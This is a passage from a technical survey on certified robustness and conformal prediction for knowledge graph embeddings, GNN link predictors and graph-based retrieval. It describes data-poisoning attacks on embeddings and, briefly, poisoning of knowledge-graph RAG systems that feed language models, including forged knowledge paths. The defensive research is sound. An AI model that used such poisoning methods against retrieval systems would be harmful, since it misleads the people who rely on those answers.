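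Retraining can change a model considerably even without an edit. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, retrained KGEs on the same triples with different random seeds. Models with good overall scores gave different answers to individual queries, and entities had different nearest neighbours from run to run. Changing only the starting vectors, the order of the triples, the random false triples or the dropout caused instability of similar size. Starting from the old vectors would probably reduce the changes, but it wouldn't provably limit them.

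Distance between vectors is also a poor measure of how retraining changes predictions. In the toy graph, a shift of just over 0.05 in one vector is enough to change the top answer. Adding (5, 5) to every entity vector moves each by about 7.1, yet TransE gives the same answers because the score depends only on the difference between head and tail. Méroué and colleagues therefore compare neighbours instead of coordinates.

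A certificate against edited triples must therefore start from the triples. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) does this with votes over random parts of the graph. It calls the work of Song and colleagues complementary because they use smoothing to evaluate a defence rather than as the defence itself.

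## Certificates against added and removed triples

*The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, appears to contain the only published certificate for KGEs against an attacker who edits triples. The method trains 100 models on random subsets of the graph and combines their votes. Its formula fails for added triples. For removed triples, it holds only if each model chooses between two answers, but Guo's models each vote for ten entities. At the settings Guo recommends, one added triple could overturn even a unanimous vote.

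### Why a ranking is harder to certify than a class

A node classifier on Cora-ML assigns each node one of seven classes, whereas a KGE trained on FB15k-237 ranks 14,541 entities for every query. The KGE's top answer stays first only if none of the other 14,540 entities can rank above it.

A tight guarantee about lower ranks requires checking the rivals together. Suppose the correct entity ranks third, and for each of 40 entities below it, some allowed attack would lift that entity above it. Checking these rivals one at a time shows only that the correct entity's rank can fall no lower than 43. But if no single attack can lift more than five of them, its rank can fall no lower than 8. Similarly, certifying nodes one at a time can give a looser bound than a collective certificate.

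The vectors cause another difficulty. In a two-layer GNN with fixed weights, an edge far from a node can't affect its prediction, but retraining an embedding model has no such limit. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*, studied this for a model that computes the probability of a link from the distance between two nodes' vectors. They flip one edge, retrain, and compare the link probabilities of all pairs before and after. Since retraining is slow, they also approximate the effect of flipping the edge between i and j by

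$$s(i,j) \approx \frac12 \sum_{k,l} \frac{1}{P_{kl}(1-P_{kl})}\left(\frac{\partial P_{kl}}{\partial a_{ij}}\right)^2$$

Here $P_{kl}$ is the predicted probability of a link between k and l, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every pair in the network because a flip changes the vectors, and every prediction depends on them. The approximation helps to find harmful flips, but it has no bound on its error, so it can't certify robustness. If training is deterministic, retraining after each possible flip would show whether a prediction is robust to any single flip. That is feasible for a small network but not for the 50 billion possible insertions in FB15k-237.

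### A vote over random subsets of triples

Guo's method keeps each triple independently with probability p, trains a KGE on the triples that remain, and repeats this 100 times. For a query (h, r, ?), each model votes for the ten entities it ranks highest, and the entity with the most votes becomes the answer. The method works with any KGE, and Guo tested it with TransE, RotatE and ComplEx, a version of DistMult with complex-valued vectors. Training the 100 models took 18 hours on one A100 GPU. A query takes 0.8 seconds on eight GPUs.

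Training KGEs on subgraphs is an older idea. *Adaptive knowledge subgraph ensemble for robust and trustworthy knowledge graph completion* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2019) used it against errors in automatically built graphs, such as when a program reads that New York was the American capital in 1789 and stores (New York, capital of, America). The method averages the models' vectors, which gives no certificate by itself, because one model trained on a poisoned subgraph could move the average by an unknown distance, whereas in a vote it could change only its own votes. The method also picks triples by random walks between triples that share a head or a tail. This preserves local connections, but an added triple can change which other triples the walk reaches. Guo's independent draws avoid that problem.

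The thesis claims that an answer with a vote share $p_A$ above one half survives any

$$\Delta^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln p_A - \ln(1-p_A)}{2\,|\ln(1-p)|} \right\rfloor$$

edits to the triples. For $p_A = 0.92$ and p = 0.7, the fraction is 2.44/2.41 = 1.01, so the claimed radius is one edit. Guo says that the guarantee is vacuous below a share of about 0.92 at this retention probability, and below about 0.96 at p = 0.8. RotatE gave the most stable answers, yet its average share was only 0.71, for which the formula gives a radius of zero.

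An appendix to the thesis claims a radius of 5 to 15 edits for 100 models and p between 0.7 and 0.9, but the formula doesn't support this. An entity with 99 of the 100 votes gets a radius of one at p = 0.7 or 0.8, and zero at p = 0.9. With all 100 votes, $1-p_A$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite radius, which can't be right because an attacker with an unlimited budget could replace the whole graph.

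### A model that breaks the formula

A base model might give the same answer on every subset of the clean graph but switch to another answer whenever one particular added triple is present. On the clean graph the vote is unanimous, so the formula certifies the answer. If an attacker then adds the triple, at p = 0.7 it appears in 70% of the subsets, and the new answer wins by about 70 votes to 30.

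The proof goes wrong in how it compares subsets of the clean graph with subsets of the attacked one. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, by |ln(1 − p)| per edit. This divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. For an added triple, the bound holds in one direction, but the divergence is infinite in the other because no subset of the clean graph contains the new triple. The votes on the clean graph therefore give no information about models trained on subsets that contain it. Inserted edges cause the same problem for GNN certificates based on random noise.

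### Bounds for additions and removals

Valid bounds are easy to derive when there are only two possible answers. Let Δ be the number of edited triples, and let

$$q = (1-p)^{\Delta}$$

be the probability that a random subset contains none of them.

If the attacker adds triples, the subsets that contain none of the new ones have the same distribution as subsets of the clean graph. The winner keeps its share $p_A$ among them and, in the worst case, loses all the others. It therefore stays ahead if

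$$p_A\,(1-p)^{\Delta} > \tfrac12$$

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) applies similar reasoning to GNNs, where random deletions sometimes stop an injected node's message from reaching its target.

If the attacker removes triples, the attacked graph's subsets are those clean subsets that already lacked all Δ triples. They make up a fraction q of the clean subsets. In the worst case, every wrong vote came from this fraction, so the wrong answer's share rises from $1-p_A$ to $(1-p_A)/q$. The winner stays ahead if

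$$p_A > 1 - \frac{(1-p)^{\Delta}}{2}$$

No better bound is possible from the vote share alone, because some base model behaves exactly as badly as each calculation assumes.

Guo's formula accepts every share of at least $1/(1+q^2)$. Since $(1-q)^2$ is always positive, this threshold is always higher than removals require and lower than additions require. For a single edit, the minimum shares are:

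| Retention p | Guo's formula | One removed triple | One added triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.556 |
| 0.3 | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.714 |
| 0.45 | 0.768 | 0.725 | 0.909 |
| 0.7 | 0.917 | 0.850 | impossible |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.950 | impossible |

If p is 0.5 or higher, an added triple reaches at least half of the models, so no vote share is high enough for a certificate. Guo recommends p between 0.7 and 0.9.

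A lower p makes additions certifiable but gives each model fewer training triples. In FB15k-237, which has 272,115 training triples, each entity appears as a head or tail 37 times on average. The next table uses an assumed vote share of 0.92 throughout, although models trained on fewer triples would probably agree less often.

| Edits to certify | Removals need p below | Additions need p below | Triple-ends per entity at the limit for additions |
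|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Replacing a triple consists of one removal and one addition. The winner then keeps at least (1 − p) − (1 − $p_A$) of the votes. With $p_A$ = 0.92 and p = 0.4, this is 0.52, just enough for a certificate.

Removals are easier to certify, but they often do more harm. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) found that KGEs generally withstood added triples better than deleted ones, with TransE as an exception. The performance of R-GCN, a GNN for knowledge graphs, dropped sharply as more triples were deleted. R-GCN would probably be a poor base model here, since a low p removes most triples before any attack.

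### Ten votes per model and only 100 models

The bounds above assume that each model votes for one of two answers. In Guo's scheme, each model votes for ten entities, so the shares add up to 10 instead of 1. An entity with a share of 0.92 can have a rival with 0.91, and a tiny change could then reverse their order. If $p_B$ is the strongest rival's share, the leader is safe against additions only if

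$$(1-p)^{\Delta}\,(1 + p_A - p_B) > 1$$

With $p_A = 0.92$ and $p_B = 0.5$, certifying one added triple requires p below 0.30. If $p_B$ is 0.91, p must be below 0.01. Guo's formula omits the rival's share, so it can also fail for removed triples. At p = 0.7, it certifies a leader with a share of 0.92 against one removal. But if the 8% of models that don't vote for the leader all lack the removed triple, the leader's share falls to 73% after the removal, and a rival with a share of 0.91 can overtake it.

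The system could avoid this problem by checking, for each entity, whether most models rank it in their top ten. This is a yes-or-no question, so the two-answer bounds apply unchanged. The output would then be a set of entities instead of a single entity.

The formula also requires the true vote share, which 100 models can only estimate. If 92 of them vote for an entity, the lower bound on its true share at 99% confidence is about 0.83. Certifying even one removed triple at p = 0.7 requires 0.85, so at least 94 models would have to agree. These figures cover one query about one entity, and a guarantee for many queries at once would require more votes.

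### The measured drop in attack success

The vote may still be a good defence even without a valid certificate. Guo tested it against two attacks. Sharma and colleagues explain that the first, MaSS, doesn't need access to the model, chooses semantically plausible triples and maintains good performance on clean triples. The second concentrated 50 edits on entities with many triples.

| Attack success rate | TransE | RotatE | ComplEx |
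|---|---|---|---|
| MaSS, no defence | 92.3% | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| MaSS, with the vote | 8.7% | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| 50 edits, with the vote | 14.3% | 11.8% | 15.2% |

The drop from 92.3% to 8.7% is far too large to be chance. With a sample of 1,000, the 95% interval for the lower figure is 7.1% to 10.6%. Guo says the test with 50 edits confirms the worst-case guarantee, but 50 edits are far outside a radius of one. The test shows that the defence resisted this attack. The table doesn't include the defence's accuracy without an attack.

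The vote helps surprisingly much, given that each added triple is still in the training subsets of about 70 of the 100 models at p = 0.7. One possible reason is that MaSS adds triples that form a path. A path of three triples stays complete in only 34% of the subsets, so most models would not be trained on all of it. An attack that needs only one triple would not have this disadvantage, so the symmetry attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which needs at most two, would be a harder test.

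### Recommendations with a certified top ten

Certificates are further developed for recommender systems, which predict links between users and items. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) certifies a user's whole list of recommendations against fake accounts, guaranteeing that at least r of the N items stay on the list. The attacker may create e fake users and give them any ratings, but can't change the ratings of genuine users.

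The method draws a random sample of s users, trains an ordinary recommender on their ratings, and repeats this 100,000 times. In the default setting, each recommender votes for one item per user in its sample. A user's final list contains the ten items with the most votes.

MovieLens-100k, a set of film ratings, has 943 users, and each sample contains 200 of them. With one fake user, 79% of the samples that include a given genuine user are free of fakes. With ten fake users, only about 9.5% are. That is far too few to guarantee that an item ranks first, but a place in the top ten is easier to guarantee, because the attacker has to get ten other items above it, and those ten must share the votes of the poisoned models. An item with more than 1/11 of the votes is always in the top ten, because ten rivals with at least as many votes would bring the total above 100%.

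This argument can certify an item against at most ten fake users, even if every clean model recommends it to the user. Ten fakes leave 9.5% of the models clean, just above the required 1/11, while eleven leave only 7.5%. On MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and samples of 500, the limit is 27 fake users, or about 0.4% of all accounts. In practice, clean models don't all agree, so most certificates cover fewer.

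Jia and colleagues also apply the theorem to the items a user liked in withheld ratings. A certified precision of 0.3 means that at least three of the ten recommendations are such items under any allowed attack. They compare *PORE* with an existing voting certificate for classifiers, which they adapt to recommendations. The adapted version considers each item separately, so it does not use the fact that the ten rivals have to share votes. On MovieLens-10M, its certified precision was zero with one fake user.

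The clean results are good. With two types of base recommender, an item-similarity method (IR) and Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), the precision of the top ten was:

| Data set | IR alone | IR with voting | BPR alone | BPR with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.324 | 0.363 |

These figures come from samples of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the certificates' defaults of 200 and 500. Larger samples are more likely to include a fake user. With 300 users per sample, the ceiling on MovieLens-100k falls from ten fake users to six.

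Jia and colleagues leave attacks that promote a chosen item as an open problem. If the certificate protects three items on a list of ten, a fraudulent product can still take one of the other seven places. However, the certificate assumes a very strong attacker. Each fake user may rate all 1,682 films in MovieLens-100k, while real users rated 106 on average. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of ratings per fake user would give stronger certificates.

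*PORE* doesn't apply directly to knowledge graphs. Each rating belongs to one user, so a sample that leaves out a fake user also leaves out all of that user's ratings. But a triple connects two entities, and an attacker can add triples between existing entities without creating a new one. The number of models is also an obstacle, since training 100,000 KGEs at 11 minutes each would take over 18,000 GPU-hours, or about two years on one GPU.

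The top-ten argument does carry over. If each KGE votes only for its first-ranked entity, an entity stays in the vote's top ten after Δ additions as long as

$$p_A\,(1-p)^{\Delta} > \tfrac{1}{11}$$

A share of 0.92 would then certify one added triple even at p = 0.7. Certifying ten added triples would require p below about 0.21 instead of 0.06, which leaves each model with up to 7.7 triple-ends per entity instead of 2.2. Shares of first places will often be much lower, because a query such as (Tim Burton, directed, ?) has several correct answers. But even a share of 0.3 would certify a place in the top ten against one addition at p = 0.69. Nobody seems to have tested such a scheme, so it isn't known how often KGEs trained on a fifth of the triples would agree.

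### Dividing the triples with a hash function

Li and colleagues certify GNNs against poisoned graphs by voting over fixed parts of the graph instead of random subsets, but no published system seems to apply this method to a KGE. In principle, the operator could hash each triple to one of k parts, train one KGE on each part and let each model vote for one entity. The margin theorem for voting would apply directly, and the certificate would cover any mixture of additions and removals.

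The top-ten guarantee is again easier than the guarantee for first place. An entity with v of the k votes has at least v − Δ after Δ edits, so it stays in the top ten if v − Δ > k/11. For FB15k-237, the largest possible certificates come from unanimous votes:

| Parts | Triples per part | Triple-ends per entity | Most edits, first place | Most edits, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27,212 | 3.7 | 5 | 9 |
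| 24 | 11,338 | 1.6 | 12 | 21 |
| 50 | 5,442 | 0.75 | 25 | 45 |
| 100 | 2,721 | 0.37 | 50 | 90 |

The first-place figures assume that the winner also wins ties.

With 50 parts, about 47% of entities would have no triple in a given part even if the triple-ends were spread evenly at random. The true figure is higher because popular entities take up a disproportionate share of the triples. If an entity has no triples in a part, it appears in that model's training only in false triples generated during training, so the model's vector for it contains no facts about it. An average entity, with 37 triple-ends, would appear in about 26 of the 50 parts, and an entity with five triples would appear in at most five.

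*AuditVotes* (2025) notes the same trade-off for GNNs, where tolerating more edits means making each part sparser. The trade-off is probably worse for a KGE, because TransE and DistMult have no node features to compensate for the missing triples.

The two kinds of voting leave each model with similar amounts of data. Under hashing, an answer with 22 of 24 votes could be certified to stay in first place against ten edits, and each part would have 1.6 triple-ends per entity. Random subsets with a similar vote share allow 2.2, but the certificate covers only additions. Hashing needs 24 models and has no sampling error, while random subsets need enough models to estimate the vote share. For a place in the top ten, 13 parts would be enough if 12 of the models agreed, and each part would have 2.9 triple-ends per entity. The original graph has 37, so an experiment would first have to show that models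 trained on so little data can answer queries at all.

### GNN link predictors and retrieval

Some link predictors use a GNN that takes the graph as input at test time, so its weights can stay fixed while edges change. These predictors should be easier to certify than a KGE, but no published certificate for them seems to exist. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) comes close. It randomly drops edges to certify a GNN encoder, which turns nodes or graphs into vectors, but its guarantee covers the class that a later classifier assigns rather than predicted links.

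The noise certificates for GNNs apply to any yes-or-no function of the graph, so they would cover a simple form of link prediction, in which a GNN predicts whether two given nodes are linked. A guarantee about ranks would need an argument over many candidates, such as the one for the top ten.

Knowledge graphs also supply facts to language models through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant material and adds it to the question before the model answers. *RAG Safety* (2025) claims to be the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on RAG systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph. *KEPo* (2026) attacks systems that build their graph from text. Ordinary poisoned passages do little harm to these systems because they tend to form isolated pieces of the graph that retrieval ranks low. *KEPo* instead forges paths that describe how the knowledge supposedly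 evolved.

Published guarantees for RAG seem to cover only text passages. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, retrieve K passages and represent every combination of n of them by a vector. They look for the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors and use the passages at its centre. The method works as long as clean combinations are in the majority:

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

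where ε is the number of poisoned passages among the K. With ten passages and combinations of two, two poisoned passages leave 28 of 45 combinations clean, which is enough. Three leave only 21.

Under this condition, Tan and colleagues bound how far poisoning can move the selected centre. In practice, their bound is three times the radius of a ball that would still contain a majority of the vectors after the attack. They measure distance as an angle, which can't exceed 180 degrees, so the bound is vacuous once the radius reaches 60 degrees. The bound also covers only the retrieved material, and a small shift could still change the language model's answer. In one experiment with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%, but the guarantee doesn't cover these measured results.

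The bound depends on how many retrieved items are poisoned. For text, an attacker who adds three passages can poison at most three results. In a knowledge graph, one added triple can connect two well-linked entities and so appear in many retrieved paths. Limiting the number of edited triples therefore doesn't limit the number of poisoned items unless the retriever also restricts how many results may use the same triple.

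## Guarantees of correctness: answer sets with stated coverage and predictions that obey rules

A robustness certificate can guarantee that a prediction stays the same even when the prediction is wrong. Conformal prediction addresses correctness by returning a set of answers that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. Other methods build logical rules into the model so that it cannot make certain mistakes.

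### From a ranking to an answer set

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, needs a trained model and some true triples that the operator has kept out of training. These calibration triples show how poorly the model can rate a true answer. For TransE, a natural measure is the distance between h + r and t. With 99 calibration queries and a target of 90%, the method has three steps:

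1. For each calibration query (h, r, ?), compute the distance of the true answer.
2. Sort the 99 distances and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new query, return every entity whose distance is at most the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.6 in the toy film graph, the answer set for (Tim Burton, directed, ?) would contain all three of his films, including Edward Scissorhands, which the graph lacks. With a threshold of 0.4, the set would contain only Alice in Wonderland and Big Fish and miss the withheld answer.

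For n calibration queries and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$-th smallest distance. If this rank is larger than n, the answer set has to contain every entity. At 90% coverage, this happens when there are fewer than nine calibration queries.

### Why the sets reach their coverage

The proof requires that the 99 calibration queries and the new query be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. This is true if all 100 are drawn at random from the same pool and the model was fixed beforehand. The new query's distance is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

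If it ranks 90th or better, at most 89 calibration distances are smaller, so it doesn't exceed the threshold. If it ranks 91st or worse, at least 90 are smaller, so it does. The true answer is therefore in the set with probability 90/100. In general,

$$1-\varepsilon \;\le\; P(\text{true answer in the set}) \;\le\; 1-\varepsilon+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper limit assumes that no two distances are equal. Ties can push coverage above it but never below the lower limit.

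The argument holds even for a poor model. Its coverage is the same, but its answer sets are larger because the true answers lie farther away, which raises the threshold.

The 90% coverage is an average over queries and over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration queries, the coverage an operator gets has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Coverage can also differ between types of query. If 80% of queries are easy and always covered, 50% coverage on the rest is enough for an average of 90%. A doctor who asks only the hard queries would then get answer sets that contain the true answer half the time.

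Zhu, Hernández and colleagues argue in *Predicate-Conditional Conformalized Answer Sets for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that medical diagnosis often needs a stronger guarantee than this average. The simplest way to get a guarantee for each relation is to compute a separate threshold for each, but that leaves little calibration data for each threshold. FB15k-237 has 17,535 validation triples for 237 relations, an average of 74 each, and rare relations have far fewer. Even with separate thresholds, the guarantee would hold only on average over each relation's queries.

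The guarantee also assumes that a query has an answer. A query such as (Big Fish, directed, ?) has none, but the method may return entities anyway. If a query has several answers, the guarantee covers only one answer, drawn in the same way as the calibration triples.

### Answer sets from six embedding models

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply conformal prediction to KGEs, in *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding*. They tested three measures of how badly an entity fits a query. NegScore is the model's plausibility score with its sign reversed. Minmax rescales each query's scores to run from 0 to 1, and Softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1.

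The table shows the average set size for the best of the three measures at 90% coverage. The top-k baseline returns a fixed number of entities for every query, set so that it covers 90% of validation queries.

| Model | WN18, top-k | WN18, conformal | FB15k, top-k | FB15k, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 48.0 | 21.0 | 336.7 | 45.2 |
| RotatE | 50.9 | 1.3 | 408.4 | 42.4 |
| RESCAL | 54.5 | 2.0 | 394.2 | 72.6 |
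| DistMult | 57.5 | 1.5 | 362.9 | 28.4 |
| ComplEx | 40.6 | 1.1 | 414.1 | 37.2 |
| ConvE | 53.2 | 1.3 | 386.0 | 44.4 |

Measured coverage was 90% or 91% in every case. The conformal sets are smaller on average because their size varies with the query. On FB15k-237, Zhu and colleagues found that the sets grew as the true answer's rank got worse, so a large set is a useful warning that the prediction is uncertain.

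Relying on the model's own probabilities works badly. One baseline adds entities to the answer set, from most to least probable, until their probabilities sum to 90%. With ComplEx, its sets contained the true answer only 28% of the time on FB15k. On WN18 they contained it 94% of the time, but each set had almost 20,000 entities.

The size of the answer sets depends heavily on the choice of measure. At 90% coverage, DistMult's sets on WN18 contain 1.5 entities with Minmax and 2,245 with NegScore. An operator should choose the measure with the smallest sets before looking at the calibration data, because otherwise the calibration queries are no longer exchangeable with new ones.

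The answer sets on WN18 are also small because the test is easy, since many of its test triples have a reversed version in the training data. FB15k has the same problem.

Calibration takes little data. On WN18, 500 calibration triples gave sets of 47.6 entities with NegScore, close to the 46.3 from the full validation set. But ten triples were too few, giving sets of more than 7,600 entities.

A harder problem is that the facts missing from a real graph are not a random sample of its triples. They probably involve obscure entities more often, and the model has little training data on those entities. Coverage measured on withheld triples may therefore overstate coverage on the missing facts that users want to predict. Zhu and colleagues are working on a version that weights calibration triples differently to correct for such shifts, starting with the case where the difference between the two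 distributions is known.

### Link prediction with a graph neural network

Links in a graph depend on each other, so it isn't obvious that they are exchangeable. *Conformalized Link Prediction on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Kang and Cheng, 2024) shows that they can be if the GNN sees neither the calibration nor the test links. Swapping a calibration link with a test link then leaves the trained model and all its scores unchanged. If the GNN had trained on the calibration links, it would fit them too well and the sets for new links would be too small.

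Their method produces an interval for a link's label, which is 1 if the link exists and 0 if it doesn't. A network first estimates a lower limit $\mu_{\text{low}}$ and an upper limit $\mu_{\text{high}}$. For a calibration link with label y, the score is

$$V = \max\big(\mu_{\text{low}}-y,\ y-\mu_{\text{high}}\big)$$

The score is positive if the label falls outside the limits. The method then widens every interval on both sides by the conformal threshold of these scores.

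Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the intervals are shorter in graphs whose node degrees follow a power law, in which a few nodes have very many links. They therefore drop some links to bring the degrees closer to this pattern. With a GCN and a target of 90%, the results were:

| Graph | Coverage | Average length | Coverage after dropping links | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 91.8% | 0.77 | 91.5% | 0.63 |
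| Protein interactions | 90.3% | 0.17 | 90.1% | 0.17 |
| Citations | 90.1% | 0.14 | 90.0% | 0.13 |
| German Credit | 91.4% | 0.96 | 91.5% | 0.71 |
| Rochester38 | 90.0% | 0.81 | 90.1% | 0.48 |

The proof doesn't cover the version that drops links, because that version drops them from the training, validation and calibration data according to their nodes' degrees but keeps every test link, so calibration and test links are no longer exchangeable. Coverage met the target in the table but fell short when Zhao and colleagues dropped too many links, which they attribute to the lost structural information. However, conformal prediction should reach its target coverage even with a poor model, so the mismatch between calibration and test links is a likelier cause.

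The 90% coverage also applies to a test set in which half the pairs are linked. In the citation graph, which has 2.9 million nodes, fewer than one in 100,000 pairs are linked. A method could reach 90% coverage on the balanced test set by covering all the unlinked pairs but only 80% of the linked ones.

### Questions that take several steps

Some questions require following a path through the graph. Answering "Where did the director of *Inception* study?" means finding Christopher Nolan first and then University College London. The method UaG (Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction at each step. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that UaG's calibration is invalid.

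The first-step threshold depends on all the calibration questions and determines which entities each question can reach in the second step, so the calibration questions' second-step scores depend on one another. The scores are not exchangeable, because the new question was not used to set this threshold and swapping it with a calibration question could change them.

This argument is sound, but Lin and colleagues go too far in calling the problem intrinsic to step-by-step calibration. An operator could avoid the problem by calibrating each step on a separate batch of questions, with the earlier thresholds already fixed. UaG also has a separate procedure for controlling the combined error, and a flaw in the step scores doesn't by itself show that this procedure fails.

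The paper's own method, CPR, calibrates on whole questions. A search retrieves candidate paths, and a small neural network scores each one. A question's score is the lowest among its paths that end in a correct answer. Because each question has a single score, the usual proof applies. The guarantee is that the answer set contains at least one correct answer.

| Questions | Target | UaG: coverage | UaG: answers per set | CPR: coverage | CPR: answers per set |
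|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 70% | 72.3% | 98.8 | 76.8% | 17.8 |
| WebQSP | 50% | 51.8% | 14.3 | 61.4% | 7.1 |
| WebQSP | 20% | 25.6% | 1.7 | 50.8% | 1.6 |
| CWQ | 70% | below target | not given | 76.6% | 24.0 |
| CWQ | 40% | 42.1% | 120.2 | 50.2% | 8.4 |

CPR's sets are much smaller at the higher targets. UaG's missed targets are weaker evidence that its calibration is invalid, because even a valid method falls slightly below its target with about half of all calibration sets, and Lin and colleagues don't report how far UaG fell short.

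CPR's coverage was 50.8% at a target of 20%, although with 283 calibration questions and no ties it should be within a few points of the target. The excess could come from many tied scores, from test questions that are easier than the calibration questions, or from a rule that always returns at least one answer. If the test questions are easier, the scores aren't exchangeable and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, even though coverage is above the target.

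The proof also has a gap when retrieval finds no correct path for a question. Such a question gets an infinite score, and if more than 30% of the calibration questions do, the threshold for a 70% target is infinite too. CPR then returns all the retrieved paths, but a question without a correct path still has no correct answer in its set. The guarantee therefore holds only for coverage targets up to the share of questions for which retrieval finds an answer. Lin and colleagues tested targets from 20% to 70%, well below the 90% that is usual elsewhere.

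### How an attacker breaks exchangeability

An attacker chooses which data to change, so the new query is no longer equally likely to take any rank. Suppose 20 of the 99 calibration distances lie below the threshold but within δ of it. An attacker who raises every true answer's distance by δ at test time cuts coverage from 90% to about 70%.

Changes to the calibration data move the threshold. If the attacker deletes the ten calibration queries with the largest distances, 89 remain, the threshold becomes the 81st smallest distance, and coverage falls to 81%. If the attacker instead adds ten false triples with enormous distances, the threshold becomes the largest of the 99 genuine distances. Coverage then rises to 99%, but the sets may become too large to be useful.

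Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, point out that prediction sets keep their average coverage when the training data is poisoned, as long as the calibration and test data remain exchangeable, because calibration is done on the poisoned model. An attacker who knows the calibration data could still undermine this guarantee by making the model do unusually well on those examples.

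Average coverage offers little protection against an attacker who targets a single fact. The symmetry attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues could push the true answer of a chosen triple out of its answer set while barely changing the average over thousands of queries.

### Sets that allow for an attack

To withstand test-time changes, a method can raise the threshold by the largest amount an attacker could add to a true answer's score. Any answer in the ordinary set on clean data is then also in the larger set after the attack, so coverage stays at 90% or more for every attack within the budget.

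For TransE, the required increase is easy to calculate. If an intruder moves the head's stored vector by at most δ after calibration, no distance changes by more than δ, so the robust set is

$$\{t :\ \lVert \tilde{\mathbf h}+\mathbf r-\mathbf t\rVert \le \tau+\delta\}$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf h}$ is the vector after the change and τ the original threshold. In the toy graph with τ = 0.6, protection against a shift of 0.5 raises the threshold to 1.1. Even if nobody has moved the vector, the set for Burton's films now also includes Burton himself and Johnny Depp. Only Helena Bonham Carter is left out.

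A GNN has no such simple limit, so most methods for test-time attacks use randomized smoothing to bound the change. The sets can grow quickly. With the noise from the earlier worked example, a set limited to answers with at least 95% of the votes would have to include those with 58% to withstand one inserted edge, and those with 35% to withstand two. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) derived tighter bounds that also cover discrete data such as graphs. Their method also handles modified calibration points, but Scholten and Günnemann note that it doesn't handle inserted or deleted ones.

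Scholten and Günnemann cover insertions, deletions and changed labels in both the training and the calibration data by splitting each dataset into separate parts and voting across them. They train one classifier on each part of the training data and base each class's score on its share of the classifiers' votes. They also compute an answer set from each part of the calibration data, and a class enters the final set if enough of these sets contain it.

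With 22 calibration parts and a target coverage of 90%, a class must appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets to enter the final set. Each poisoned calibration point affects only one of the 22 sets, so a class that appears in all of them stays in the final set after four poisoned points but may drop out after five. It would take at least 18 poisoned points to add a class that appears in none.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 images, which have ten classes:

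| What the attacker can poison | Parts | Average set size | Poisoned points | Sets that provably lose no class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data | 22 | 0.94 | 4 | over 93% |
| Training data | 100 | 3.18 | 4 | over 34% |
| Both | 100 and 40 | 3.41 | 3 of each | over 31% |

The average set size of 0.94 is below one because some sets are empty, which a 90% coverage target permits. Protection against poisoned training data makes the sets more than three times as large, because each classifier is trained on a hundredth of the data.

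These figures for individual sets also imply a lower bound on average coverage. Under attack, a set can miss the true class only if it already did so on clean data or if the attack can remove a class from it. Coverage therefore stays above about 83% with four poisoned calibration points, but the same calculation guarantees only about 25% with four poisoned training points.

Coverage on clean data depends partly on the assumption that the 22 sets miss the true class independently, because the rule of 18 out of 22 comes from a binomial distribution. This assumption may not hold, since all the sets use the same score on the same image and their errors tend to coincide. Measured coverage was 90.2%, so the effect seems to be small here.

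Nobody appears to have applied this method to a KGE. The calibration half would be easy, because it requires no retraining and FB15k-237 has enough validation triples for 100 parts of about 175 each. The training half would have too few triples in each part, as with any vote over separate parts of a knowledge graph, so the answer sets would probably contain much of the graph.

### Models that cannot break a stated constraint

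Constraints can rule out some errors with certainty. One such constraint is that only a person can direct something and only a film can be directed. In *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models*, Loconte and colleagues (2023) build constraints like this into KGEs by converting the KGEs into probabilistic circuits. These circuits are networks of sums and products that represent a probability distribution and allow fast, exact calculations on it.

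An ordinary KGE score isn't a probability. Turning it into one requires dividing by the total over all possible triples, of which FB15k-237 has about 50 billion. Scores can also be negative. Loconte and colleagues solve the second problem either by keeping all values non-negative or by squaring the score. For DistMult, the squared version is

$$P(h,r,t) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_i h_i r_i t_i\Big)^2$$

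Its total Z splits into separate sums over heads, relations and tails:

$$Z = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_h h_i h_j\Big)\Big(\sum_r r_i r_j\Big)\Big(\sum_t t_i t_j\Big)$$

With 1,000 coordinates, this takes thousands of times fewer multiplications than adding up all triples one by one. The same approach works for RESCAL, TuckER and ComplEx.

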